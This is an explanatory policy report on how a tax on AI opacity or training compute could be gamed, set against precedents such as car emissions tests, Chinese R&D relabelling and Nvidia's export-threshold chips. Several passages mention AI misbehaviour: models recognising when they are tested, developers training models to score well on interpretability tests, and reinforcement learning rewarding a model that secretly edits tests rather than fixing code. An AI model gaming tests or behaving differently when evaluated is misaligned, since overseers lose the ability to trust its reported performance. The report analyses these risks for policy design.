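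Permits cost about €10 a tonne on average in those years and were often close to free, so a small effect is unsurprising. The quickest way to cut emissions was to run gas-fired power stations more and coal-fired ones less, which required no invention. Something similar had happened in the United States, where patents for controlling sulphur pollution fell steeply after a permit market replaced older rules in 1995.

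### How much of this is disputed

Researchers have disagreed about whether carbon prices lead to invention. Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli (2021), in *The effect of carbon pricing on technological change for full energy decarbonization*, reviewed the evidence and found at most a negligible effect on technological change and none on investment in zero-carbon technology. Van den Bergh and Savin (2021), in *Impact of carbon pricing on low carbon innovation*, replied that the reviewers had overlooked studies and expected too much, and that the effect on invention was small but real. Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli (2022) then accepted that carbon prices had caused "weak innovation increases" but still found no sign that they had led to zero-carbon investment. The two sides are now fairly close on invention and differ mainly on whether a small increase matters much.

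Evidence comparing prices with other policies is more mixed. Hasna, Hatton and colleagues (2025), in *The Drivers and Macroeconomic Impacts of Low-Carbon Innovation*, find that climate policies overall increase low-carbon patenting. *Environmental Policies and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, another International Monetary Fund paper, finds a statistically significant increase only for non-price policies, such as emission limits and research subsidies. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, cites one study that finds no effect from price-based policies and another that finds a negative effect. By contrast, research summarised in HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2026) found that market prices increased clean invention, while Germany's stricter air-pollution rules of the early 2000s did not. These studies cover different countries, periods and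 levels of strictness, and many of the prices were low. They offer little support for the idea that taxes are generally better than rules at producing new technology.

The evidence that carbon prices cut emissions is stronger, though also disputed. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes. On average, emissions fell by 10.4 per cent, or by 6.8 per cent after a correction for journals' preference for striking results. Differences in the carbon price did not explain why some schemes worked better than others, and the researchers suggest that local conditions matter more. China's pilot schemes, for example, cut emissions by more than average despite low prices, probably because Chinese companies had cheap ways to cut them.

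Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, object that most of the 80 studies are too weak to support this conclusion. The original analysis excluded studies with a doubtful design in one test and studies too small to detect the effect in another. Piseddu and colleagues applied both tests together, using the typical effect size for each scheme, and only 91 of the 483 estimates passed. Those estimates support nine of the 21 schemes, eight in China and one in the north-eastern United States. The median carbon price was $12 a tonne, and the critics argue that the effect of so low a price is almost impossible to separate from everything else that affects emissions, not that carbon prices fail. A small AI tax would be just as hard to evaluate, and having far fewer AI developers than power stations to study would add to the difficulty.

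### What the successful taxes had going for them

The sugar levy worked quickly because manufacturers already knew how to make a substitute. European power companies likewise had gas-fired stations available, and they used those long before they invented much new technology. Carmakers had to develop their substitute, which took decades even where fuel was expensive.

All these taxes also used measures that nobody seriously disputed. Sugar content is on the label, a pump meters fuel, and engineers can calculate carbon dioxide from the fuel a plant burns. For Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, instruments in the chimneys measure the emissions directly. Opacity has no comparable measure, except perhaps for very large differences in opaque serial depth.

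A company also has to believe that the tax will last. Soft drink makers had two years' notice and could expect to avoid the levy on every bottle for as long as it stayed in force. If an AI redesign costs $60 million upfront and saves $20 million in tax a year, the developer needs three years to recover the cost. Popular models often stay on sale for less than a year, so the tax would have to last through several generations of models, and the developer would have to expect the next legislature to keep it.

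A tax on data centres' electricity meets all three conditions, because engineers know many ways to save power, and utilities have metered and charged for it for over a century. Faivre and Cen expect that such a tax could lead companies to develop more efficient ways of training and running models, but a more efficient model is not necessarily easier to understand.

### What safer AI costs now

The cost of making AI safer depends heavily on the kind of safety. Filters against misuse now add little to the cost of running a model. In January 2025 Anthropic described a system that checks users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. It increased the computing needed to serve users by 23.7 per cent and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. A year later the company reported a new version that added about 1 per cent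 to computing. This version runs a check on the model's internal numbers that takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious conversations to a filter that needs more.

For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on serving users, the added cost would have fallen from about $1.2 billion to $50 million. If assessors err 20 per cent of the time in each direction, the break-even tax would have fallen from about $2 billion to $83 million. A tax on unfiltered models could therefore be fairly small, and an inspector could check that a filter works by sending it forbidden requests. The tax would have no effect on developers like Anthropic that already use filters, but it might persuade others to adopt them. It would be less effective for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter. It would also do little for interpretability, because a filter can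 block a dangerous answer without anyone understanding how the model produced it.

Keeping a model's written reasoning readable takes more computing, but it is harder to say how much more. Guan and colleagues, who devised OpenAI's monitorability tests, found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing overall. If a terse model writes 1,000 tokens for a task and a readable one writes 3,000, and computing costs $6 per million tokens, the readable model costs 1.2 cents more per task, or $12 million more over a billion tasks. Users would also wait longer for each answer, and the developer could lose more from their impatience than from the extra computing.

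Developers facing a surcharge on hidden reasoning would have a ready alternative, because ordinary models already reason in text. It is hard for outsiders to estimate how much developers could save by hiding the reasoning. But if AI research resembles car research, an early surcharge would work best. Once a company has spent years learning to build models that reason in hidden numbers, it will be good at improving them and reluctant to go back to text.

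Models built from the start to be interpretable are much further behind. In November 2025 OpenAI described small language models whose training forces nearly all the connections inside them to zero. Having so few connections let researchers follow exactly how a model decided, for example, which kind of quotation mark should end a piece of text. But such a model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for both training and use, as an ordinary model of equal ability. The developer that spends $5 billion a year on serving users would have to spend at least $500 billion, and no tax could make that switch worthwhile without putting the company out of business.

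Other approaches may sacrifice less capability. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released a model with 8 billion parameters that links each word it writes to concepts people can recognise and to its training data. The company said the model was about 90 per cent as capable as existing models. That is encouraging for a small model, but even a slight disadvantage can matter a lot in competition with the most advanced models.

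In narrow uses, interpretable systems can be almost as accurate as opaque ones. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They found that a simple formula based only on age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate. Even a modest tax could change which system is chosen in a case like this. But courts could also just require the simple formula, since they would lose almost no accuracy.

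### When there is nothing to switch to

No interpretable model can yet replace the most advanced opaque ones, so a tax on opacity at the frontier would not lead developers to switch to interpretable designs. If an opaque model earns $1 billion a year and its developer has no alternative, a $100 million tax would reduce those earnings to $900 million without changing the model. A tax above $1 billion would make the developer withdraw it. With a tax between those amounts, customers would pay more and use AI a little less. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent price rise would reduce use by about 5 per cent. That reduction might be worthwhile if every use does some harm, but a tax on use would achieve it without anyone having to measure opacity.

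The tax could also make interpretability research more profitable. Suppose a developer expects to owe $100 million a year in tax and is considering a research project with a 10 per cent chance of producing an interpretable substitute in three years. The substitute would earn $60 million a year less before tax than the opaque model, so switching to it would save the developer $40 million a year. If the developer expects the tax to last ten years, it would save that amount for seven years, and the project is worth up to $28 million (10 per cent of $280 million). If it expects the tax to last only four years, the project is worth up to $4 million.

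The research would be worth more than $28 million to everyone else. If the project succeeded and the developer published the method, as AI researchers often do, its rivals could also use it to avoid the tax. Ten companies in the same position would together save $2.8 billion over the seven years, but each would base its research spending on its own $280 million in savings. Each would also have some reason to wait for another company to pay for the project.

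## Relabelling, faked measurements and designs just below a threshold

A developer may be able to cut its tax bill without making its systems safer or easier to understand. It could record ordinary engineering as safety work, train a model to do well on the official test, or adjust a design just enough to get under a threshold. Companies have responded to other taxes and rules in all these ways, and economists have found methods to detect each one.

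### Office costs recorded as research

Relabelling means changing how a company describes or records an activity without changing the activity. In China it could earn a company a large tax cut. From 2008 the standard tax on profits was 25 per cent, but certified high-tech companies paid 15 per cent. To qualify, companies with annual sales above 200 million yuan had to spend at least 3 per cent of their sales on research, medium-sized companies at least 4 per cent, and small ones at least 6 per cent.

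Suppose a company had sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and a research budget of 6.6 million. If it raised its reported research spending to 9 million, its tax would fall by 3 million a year. To reach 9 million, it could spend another 2.4 million on research, or it could record 2.4 million of its travel and office costs as research and get the same tax cut at almost no extra cost.

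Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, looked for relabelling in the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Chinese accounting rules treat research as an administrative expense, so a company that relabels office costs as research reports lower other administrative expenses. At the threshold for large companies, these other expenses dropped by 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending those companies had to report. Medium-sized and small companies showed even larger drops at their own thresholds, and no group showed a drop at another group's threshold.

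The economists estimated that 24.2 per cent of the reported research was relabelled. Part of the drop could have an innocent explanation, since a company that started tracking its research costs more carefully would show a similar drop. Companies seem to have adjusted the figures that nobody outside could check. They could also have reached the required percentage by understating their sales, but there was no sign of that, probably in part because the tax authority held invoices from their business partners.

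A tax break for safety research would invite the same behaviour. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a manager could honestly record that work under either heading. An auditor could use the Chinese study's method and check whether reported safety spending rose just as product engineering fell, while the same staff continued the same projects. But Chen and colleagues had 1.2 million tax records to compare, and there are only a few large AI developers, so an auditor would have to go through each one's projects individually.

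### A green credit for adding diesel

Relabelling can be expensive for a government even when companies obey the law. Paper mills have long burned black liquor, a by-product of turning wood into pulp, to make steam. The United States offered a tax credit of 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel that a company mixed with an ordinary fuel such as diesel. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit*, the mixture needed only 0.1 per cent ordinary fuel, and a mill could claim the credit for fuel it burned in its own boilers. A mill that added one gallon of diesel to 999 gallons of black liquor could therefore claim $499.50. If it owed less than that in fuel tax, the government paid the difference in cash.

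The Associated Press reported that International Paper received $71.6 million from the credit for a single month. Recycling Today, citing a European paper-industry group, reported a total of about $4 billion so far and a forecast of $7 billion to $8 billion by the end of 2009. The European group had an interest in complaining about American subsidies, but it was right that the credit brought no environmental benefit, because the mills had already burned black liquor for decades without it.

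This relabelling was easy to detect, because anyone could compare what the mills burned before and after they began claiming the credit, though it was harder to stop. The committee's proposal excluded fuels made from paper by-products, but until 2010 black liquor also qualified for a separate biofuel credit. The Tax Adviser explains that a mill could repay the first credit and claim the second.

A tax break for interpretable AI could go wrong in a similar way. If the law gave a lower rate to any model that came with a tool for explaining its answers, a developer could attach a tool that explained one answer in a thousand and still qualify. The law would have to specify what share of the model's answers the tool must explain, and how well.

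### Cars that do better in the laboratory

European carmakers could influence the measurement itself, so they had no need to relabel anything. Before 2007 Europe had no binding limit on cars' fuel consumption, although Britain had based its annual car tax on official carbon dioxide emissions since 2001. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. Over the next few years several more countries tied car taxes to the same test. Carmakers that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 a car.

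In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) calculated how much more fuel each type of car used on the road than in the laboratory. They used a Dutch fuel-card company's records of 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers, who entered their mileage each time. The gap rose from about 12 per cent for cars released in the late 1990s to almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. About 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the policies began was false.

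Less careful driving probably doesn't explain why the gap grew. If people drove efficient cars less carefully because fuel cost them less, the gap should have grown faster for diesel cars, which use less fuel than petrol cars, and it did not. The gap grew substantially for every major carmaker.

Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests. According to press and industry accounts, they taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the side mirrors and overinflated the tyres. Much of this was probably legal, because the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test cars. Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

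A developer could do something similar by training its model on the kinds of questions interpretability assessors use. The model's written reasoning might become very clear on those questions without becoming clearer on anything else. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Apollo's work with Astra suggested.

Motorists' fuel purchases exposed the carmakers because they provided a second measurement of fuel consumption. Opacity has no such everyday measurement, and the nearest substitute is probably a second test that the developer has never seen. If a model scores 90 on the official test and 65 on a fresh test of the same kind, the official score is suspect. But European cars used more fuel on the road than in the laboratory even before 2007, and the growth of that gap afterwards pointed to cheating. A government would therefore need to run both kinds of test for a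 year or two before its tax began, to establish the normal gap.

### Why the buyers did not complain

According to Reynaert and Sallee, buyers mostly gained from the false ratings. Complying honestly with a strict limit is expensive, and carmakers pass part of that cost on to buyers, so cheating keeps prices lower. Misleading labels lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, but in the economists' simulations that loss was only about a tenth as large as the effect on prices. If no policy depends on the ratings, buyers lose, because a carmaker can charge more for a car by exaggerating its efficiency.

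Everyone affected by climate change bore the cost of the missing carbon reductions, which was $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014 at $40 per ton of carbon. The limit also roughly tripled what a carmaker could gain by cheating while its rivals stayed honest.

If AI works the same way, customers won't do much to police a tax on opacity, because a developer that games the test can charge them less and most of the harm falls on other people. Some customers would still object. A bank that has to justify in court why it refused a customer needs accurate explanations, so it has more to lose from a false score than a motorist does.

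### Just on the right side of the line

A notch gives companies a strong reason to stay just on the cheaper side of the jump in tax. Suppose a government charges $1 million for any model with an opacity score above 50, and lowering the score by one point costs a developer $300,000. A developer whose model scores 53 can spend $900,000 to reach 50 and save $1 million in tax. At 54 the change would cost $1.2 million, so the developer pays the tax. If ten models would otherwise have had each score, the result is:

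| Opacity score | Models without the tax | Models with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 51 | 10 | 0 |
| 52 | 10 | 0 |
| 53 | 10 | 0 |
| 54 | 10 | 10 |

Economists call the cluster at 50 bunching. In real data they cannot observe how many models would have had each score without the tax, so they estimate this by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at scores well away from the threshold. Here the curve would predict ten models at 50, which leaves 30 that the tax must have moved there.

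Bunching just below a threshold shows that companies responded to it, but not whether the response did any good. Irn-Bru's new recipe is just under the British sugar levy's threshold, but it has less than half as much sugar as the old one. A model that went from 51 to 50 would save its developer the same tax as one that went from 53 to 50, though it improved only a third as much.

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, a charge on new cars with high fuel consumption, rises in steps, or notches. A car that does 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, and one that does 14.4 owes $5,400, although the second uses only about six more gallons of petrol over 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) found more cars just on the lower-tax side of the notches than chance would explain, especially among models that sold well. They found similar clusters where no tax was at stake,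 because the fuel-economy label in American showrooms rounds to a whole number. A rating of 29.49 becomes 29 and 29.50 becomes 30, and carmakers adjusted cars to get the higher number. When Canada introduced taxes and rebates with thresholds in March 2007, apparently surprising the industry, carmakers modified models that were close to a threshold. Sallee and Slemrod concluded that the small adjustments around the American tax's notches did society more harm than good.

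Japan's rules had a worse effect, because they set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars bunched at the weights where the next easier target began. They estimate that the rules led carmakers to add an average of 110 kilograms to 10 per cent of Japanese cars. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. By a rough calculation based on deaths in accidents, the added weight cost about $1 billion a year.

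The Japanese rules were meant to avoid demanding the most from the carmakers that would find it hardest to improve. A legislature might make a similar concession for large AI models. Suppose it taxed opaque serial depth only above 500 units per billion parameters. The Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and a depth of 21,235 would be well over its 13,000 allowance. Its developer could avoid the tax by adding about 16.5 billion useless parameters, provided they added no depth.

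### Nvidia's chips for China

AI chips have already been redesigned several times to fall just below thresholds in export rules. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a version of the much more powerful H100 that also exchanged data more slowly than the original.

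In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on data exchange. The new limits were based on a chip's total processing power and its processing power per square millimetre, the second to keep buyers from combining many small chips. For many chips, restrictions now began at a processing-power score of 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, though the government later licensed some sales.

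The A800 lost very little performance, but the second set of limits forced a larger sacrifice, and the H20 had about 85 per cent less processing power than the H100. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, though, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users, so the chip was more useful than you would expect from its processing power alone.

Nvidia got around the first export limit within weeks, while the government took a year to respond to the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. Officials could rewrite the export limits themselves, but Congress would usually have to pass a new law to change what a tax applies to. By then, a developer might have replaced the taxed model.

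Developers could also design around a threshold on training compute. If training runs above 10^26 operations were taxed, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 could train three specialised models with a third of the computing each, then merge them. In 2024 researchers at Meta did this on a small scale for engineering reasons, training copies of a model separately on mathematics, computer code and encyclopedia text before merging them. Legislators could apply the threshold to all the computing behind the finished product, but they would have to decide whether to include the computing used to train older models whose answers became training data, and how far back to count.

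### What counts as AI

Some companies would avoid the tax by arguing that their product is not AI. Faivre and Cen expect most legal definitions of AI to be brittle, because a company can rename a system or change its design slightly to fall just outside them. It is unclear, for example, whether a company counts as a developer if it adapts another company's model, or if it only writes elaborate instructions for one. If any further training makes a company taxable, small firms may skip training that would make a model better suited to their purpose.

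Manufacturers have designed physical products around tax definitions. Sallee and Slemrod mention that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers introduced a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. In Indonesia, where motorcycles were taxed less than cars, a three-wheeled motorcycle appeared that seated up to eight passengers. Relabelling software takes less work, since a company can call a product "decision support" without changing any code.

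If a government taxes AI activities, a company can describe its internal projects as something else. If the tax instead covers everything an AI company does, the company can move its AI work into a separate firm. Faivre and Cen say that some of these changes may be acceptable and that lawmakers should decide in advance which ones are.

A tax on purchased model calls would encourage companies to run models themselves. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on calls to an outside model and could do the same work for $21 million by running an open model on its own chips. A 3 per cent tax raises the cost of buying to $20.6 million, so the company keeps buying. A 10 per cent tax raises it to $22 million, so the company moves the work in-house, where it owes no tax and any harm from the model continues. Faivre and Cen think few ordinary companies would build their own AI to avoid a low tax,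 because building it is expensive. That is probably true of building a model from scratch, but downloading one costs far less. They also suggest taxing data centres alongside calls, which would cover in-house work as well.

A tax on profits or electricity would avoid the need for a definition, but it might have little to do with the harm. Under Faivre and Cen's idea of taxing companies that advertise AI products, everything such a company did in data centres could be taxable, so nobody would have to work out which servers were running AI. But a company would pay the tax only if it were smaller than the extra profit from advertising its product as AI. If that profit were $5 million a year, the company would pay a $3 million tax, but it would avoid an $8 million tax by dropping the word "AI" and selling the same product. The leading laboratories could hardly pretend to sell something else,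 so the approach would work best on the companies that are easiest to identify anyway. It would miss a bank that used AI internally and never advertised it.

### Making it harder to cheat

A tax that changes smoothly removes the extra reward for designing a product just past a threshold. The Gas Guzzler Tax falls in steps from $6,400 at 12.5 miles per gallon to nothing at 22.5. If it fell in a straight line between those points, each extra tenth of a mile per gallon would cut the tax by $64, instead of by $900 at one threshold and nothing between thresholds. Carmakers would then have the same incentive to improve a car's fuel economy wherever it started in that range.

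Smooth schedules have a drawback when relabelling is easy. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary tax credit for research worked better than a threshold if companies had little incentive to relabel, but a threshold could work better if they could relabel easily. When every company can claim a credit, auditors have more companies to check, while a threshold lets them concentrate on the companies that apply. This matters less for the most advanced AI, since a tax authority could audit all the leading developers every year. A smooth schedule therefore looks better for those developers, and a simple exemption makes more sense for the thousands of small companies that build on their models.

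Better measurement has reduced the problem with cars but not solved it. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017), a comparison by a transport research organisation, attributes the comparatively slow growth of America's gap between official and real-world fuel use to extensive retesting and penalties for false fuel-economy figures. Europe began introducing a more realistic test in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) estimates the gap at 37 per cent for cars registered in 2016, just before the change, using figures that German drivers reported online. Meters inside the cars put it at 18 per cent for those registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for 2023.

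Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or a fuel engine, do much worse. Their real emissions in 2023 were about five times the official value, mainly because the test greatly overestimates how much people drive them on battery power. Carmakers benefit from this without having to manipulate the test. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, a campaign group's analysis of official data, carmakers are lobbying to cancel a correction planned for 2027. AI developers would have just as much reason to lobby over how assessors calculate an opacity score.

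The meters are a more promising remedy because they record fuel use on the road. New European cars have had to carry them since 2021, and the latest data from the European Environment Agency cover nearly 10 million vehicles. Díaz and colleagues recommend using these data to tighten a carmaker's future targets if the gap between its cars' test results and road results grows, which would remove much of the reward for a flattering test result. Under an AI tax, assessors could compare official test scores with scores on a random sample of real use, but they would need access to customers' conversations, which some developers have promised not to keep.

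Secret tests would make it harder to train for the assessment. In the earlier example of a faked result, if secret tests raised the share of fakes that assessors flag from 40 to 60 per cent, the tax needed to prompt a real redesign would fall from $150 million to $100 million. But a company has to be able to challenge its tax bill, and it can't do that properly without seeing the questions. Assessors could publish each year's test after the bills went out and write a new one for the next year. They would then have to show that the new test was no harder than the old one, because a harder test might raise a developer's tax even if its model had not changed.

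Legislatures cannot foresee every trick, so many tax systems have a general rule against avoidance. The US Congress put one into statute in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction lowers a company's tax only if it meaningfully changes the company's economic position and has a substantial purpose besides saving tax. The rule might catch a developer that split a training run solely to stay below a threshold. It would be much less useful against a company that moved its AI work in-house, because the company could say it wanted to keep its data private, and that might well be true.

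## Shifts to untaxed methods and untaxed places

A developer can also lower its tax by changing how it works in a way that creates a different danger. Economists call this substitution. Unlike relabelling, it reduces the taxed quantity, but it also increases an untaxed risk. For example, if a developer halves its training compute and makes up the difference with a riskier training method, its tax return is accurate, but its model may be more dangerous than before.

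### Less debt, riskier loans

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, many European countries taxed banks' borrowing, because debt makes a bank fragile. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and other assets, funded by €95 billion of debt and €5 billion of shareholders' money (equity). If the assets lose more than 5 per cent of their value, the bank cannot repay what it owes. With €7 billion of equity, it could survive a loss of up to 7 per cent.

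The levies were small. According to the Tax Foundation, Sweden charged 0.05 per cent of a bank's liabilities other than equity and insured deposits, and Britain charged between 0.05 and 0.10 per cent on a similar base. At 0.10 per cent, a bank that replaced €2 billion of taxable debt with equity would save €2 million a year in tax.

Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2019), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, found that banks exposed to the levies relied more on equity but also took on riskier assets. If the bank in the example raised its equity to €7 billion and swapped government bonds for speculative property loans, a bad year might cost it €8 billion instead of €4 billion. That loss would exceed its equity, so the bank would fail in a year it would have survived before the levy.

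In an earlier version of the study, Devereux and colleagues (2013) found that the levies made banks with plenty of equity safer overall, because the fall in borrowing outweighed the extra risk in their assets. At banks with little equity, the two effects cancelled out exactly. The published article also concludes that any fall in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to the financial system.

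### Fewer cigarettes, deeper puffs

Smokers may have responded to cigarette taxes in a similar way. In *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption and Smoking Intensity*, Adda and Cornaglia (2005) estimated how much nicotine American smokers absorbed from their levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Smokers who faced higher taxes smoked fewer cigarettes, but their cotinine levels stayed about the same, so they must have got more nicotine from each one. A smoker who cut down from 20 cigarettes a day to 16 would need 25 per cent more nicotine from each to absorb as much as before. Smokers who get more nicotine by inhaling more deeply also take in more tar, so counting cigarettes would exaggerate the benefit to health.

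This result is disputed. In *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption, and Smoking Intensity*, Abrevaya and Puzzello (2012) retested it with a larger sample from the same survey and years, using cigarette prices as well as taxes. They also measured uncertainty differently. If 500 smokers live in the same state, they all face the same tax, so they do not provide 500 independent tests of its effect. Treating them as independent can make a weak result look certain. Adda and Cornaglia (2013) replied with data from 1988 to 2006. The bank levies are a safer precedent than the cigarette taxes.

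### The dispute over pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same argument about AI in late 2026. It concerned a voluntary limit, but a tax on the same measure would give developers similar reasons to change their methods.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is about 0.92. The model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens. Lower is better.

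In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

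Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss can serve as a general measure of progress even if AI does most of the development. He expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and current ways of auditing models to keep getting worse. OpenAI is approaching that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Loss also has an advantage over training compute as a measure, because it falls when developers find better methods, even if they use no more computing.

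Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with three objections. One was that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
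| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to the stages after pretraining.

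Another objection was that developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every word containing one. Its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would be hard to call tricks.

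Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have a total loss of 12 on the same passage, and one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and an outside body could test every model on the same text.

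Kaplan's remaining objection is the closest parallel to the bank levies. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has thousands of sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents.

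The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki also wanted limits based on other measurements, and had already acknowledged that loss doesn't capture progress outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss, along with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree with most of the criticisms but still think a limit on loss would be worth having, because it would provide time and the industry could amend it later.

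Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the leading closed models follow the same pattern, a limit on pretraining loss could slow progress by about half at most. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers who could no longer lower pretraining loss would put more effort into post-training.

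A tax on low loss would have the same weaknesses, and a legislature would take longer to fix them than developers would to revise a voluntary standard.

### Where a tax on training compute would lead

Training compute is easier to count than loss, and a tax on it could include reinforcement learning, as California's definition does. If the tax covered only pretraining, developers could avoid it most obviously by shifting to reinforcement learning. This can be dangerous because reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a good result. If a coding exercise counts as solved whenever the tests pass, a model that secretly edits the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program, and training strengthens the habit. Better exercises reduce the problem, so the method need not be dangerous, but a developer in a hurry to replace lost pretraining may not check thousands of them carefully.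 A legislature could not easily tax the riskier exercises at a higher rate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make bad traits more common, though this work is at an early stage.

Developers can also reduce their tax through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the tax on a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations is $500 million. A smaller model trained on the larger model's answers with 10^25 operations would be taxed only $10 million, and may have many of the same abilities. The main risk is that dangerous abilities spread to more developers, some of whom will not copy the safeguards. Counting a share of the larger model's computing toward the smaller model's tax would reduce the savings, but that is hard to enforce when the models belong to different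 companies.

A developer could also train less and let the model reason for longer each time someone uses it. Suppose the developer can get the same quality by spending either $200 million on training and 1 cent on computing for each task, or $100 million on training and 2 cents a task. Over 12 billion tasks, the first plan costs $320 million and the second $340 million, so the developer chooses the first. A 50 per cent tax on training raises the totals to $420 million and $390 million. The developer now chooses the second plan, which halves its training compute but uses $20 million more computing in total.

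Shifting computing from training to serving customers is probably the least worrying substitution, as long as the model reasons in readable text, because people can then inspect more of its work. But it makes testing before release harder, because a model that seems harmless when it runs for a minute may be able to do something dangerous when a customer pays to run it for a day. Taxing the computing used to serve customers at the same rate as training would remove the reason to switch.

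A government taxing electricity would welcome more efficient training, but the same response could defeat a tax meant to restrain dangerous abilities. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing, at a cost of roughly $500,000. Magic used about half as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, so under a tax of $1 per 10^18 operations it would owe around $160,000, compared with about $8 million for the amount of computing DeepSeek used. Companies already have strong reasons to look for such savings, and a tax would give them another. Once the methods spread, small developers that no tax authority is watching could build models that only large companies could afford before.

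Repealing a tax could also leave the field moving faster. Larsen and colleagues warn that this could happen with a limit on loss, because companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using fully. Under a compute tax, developers would use new methods straight away, but if a later legislature repealed the tax, they could suddenly afford much more computing to run them on.

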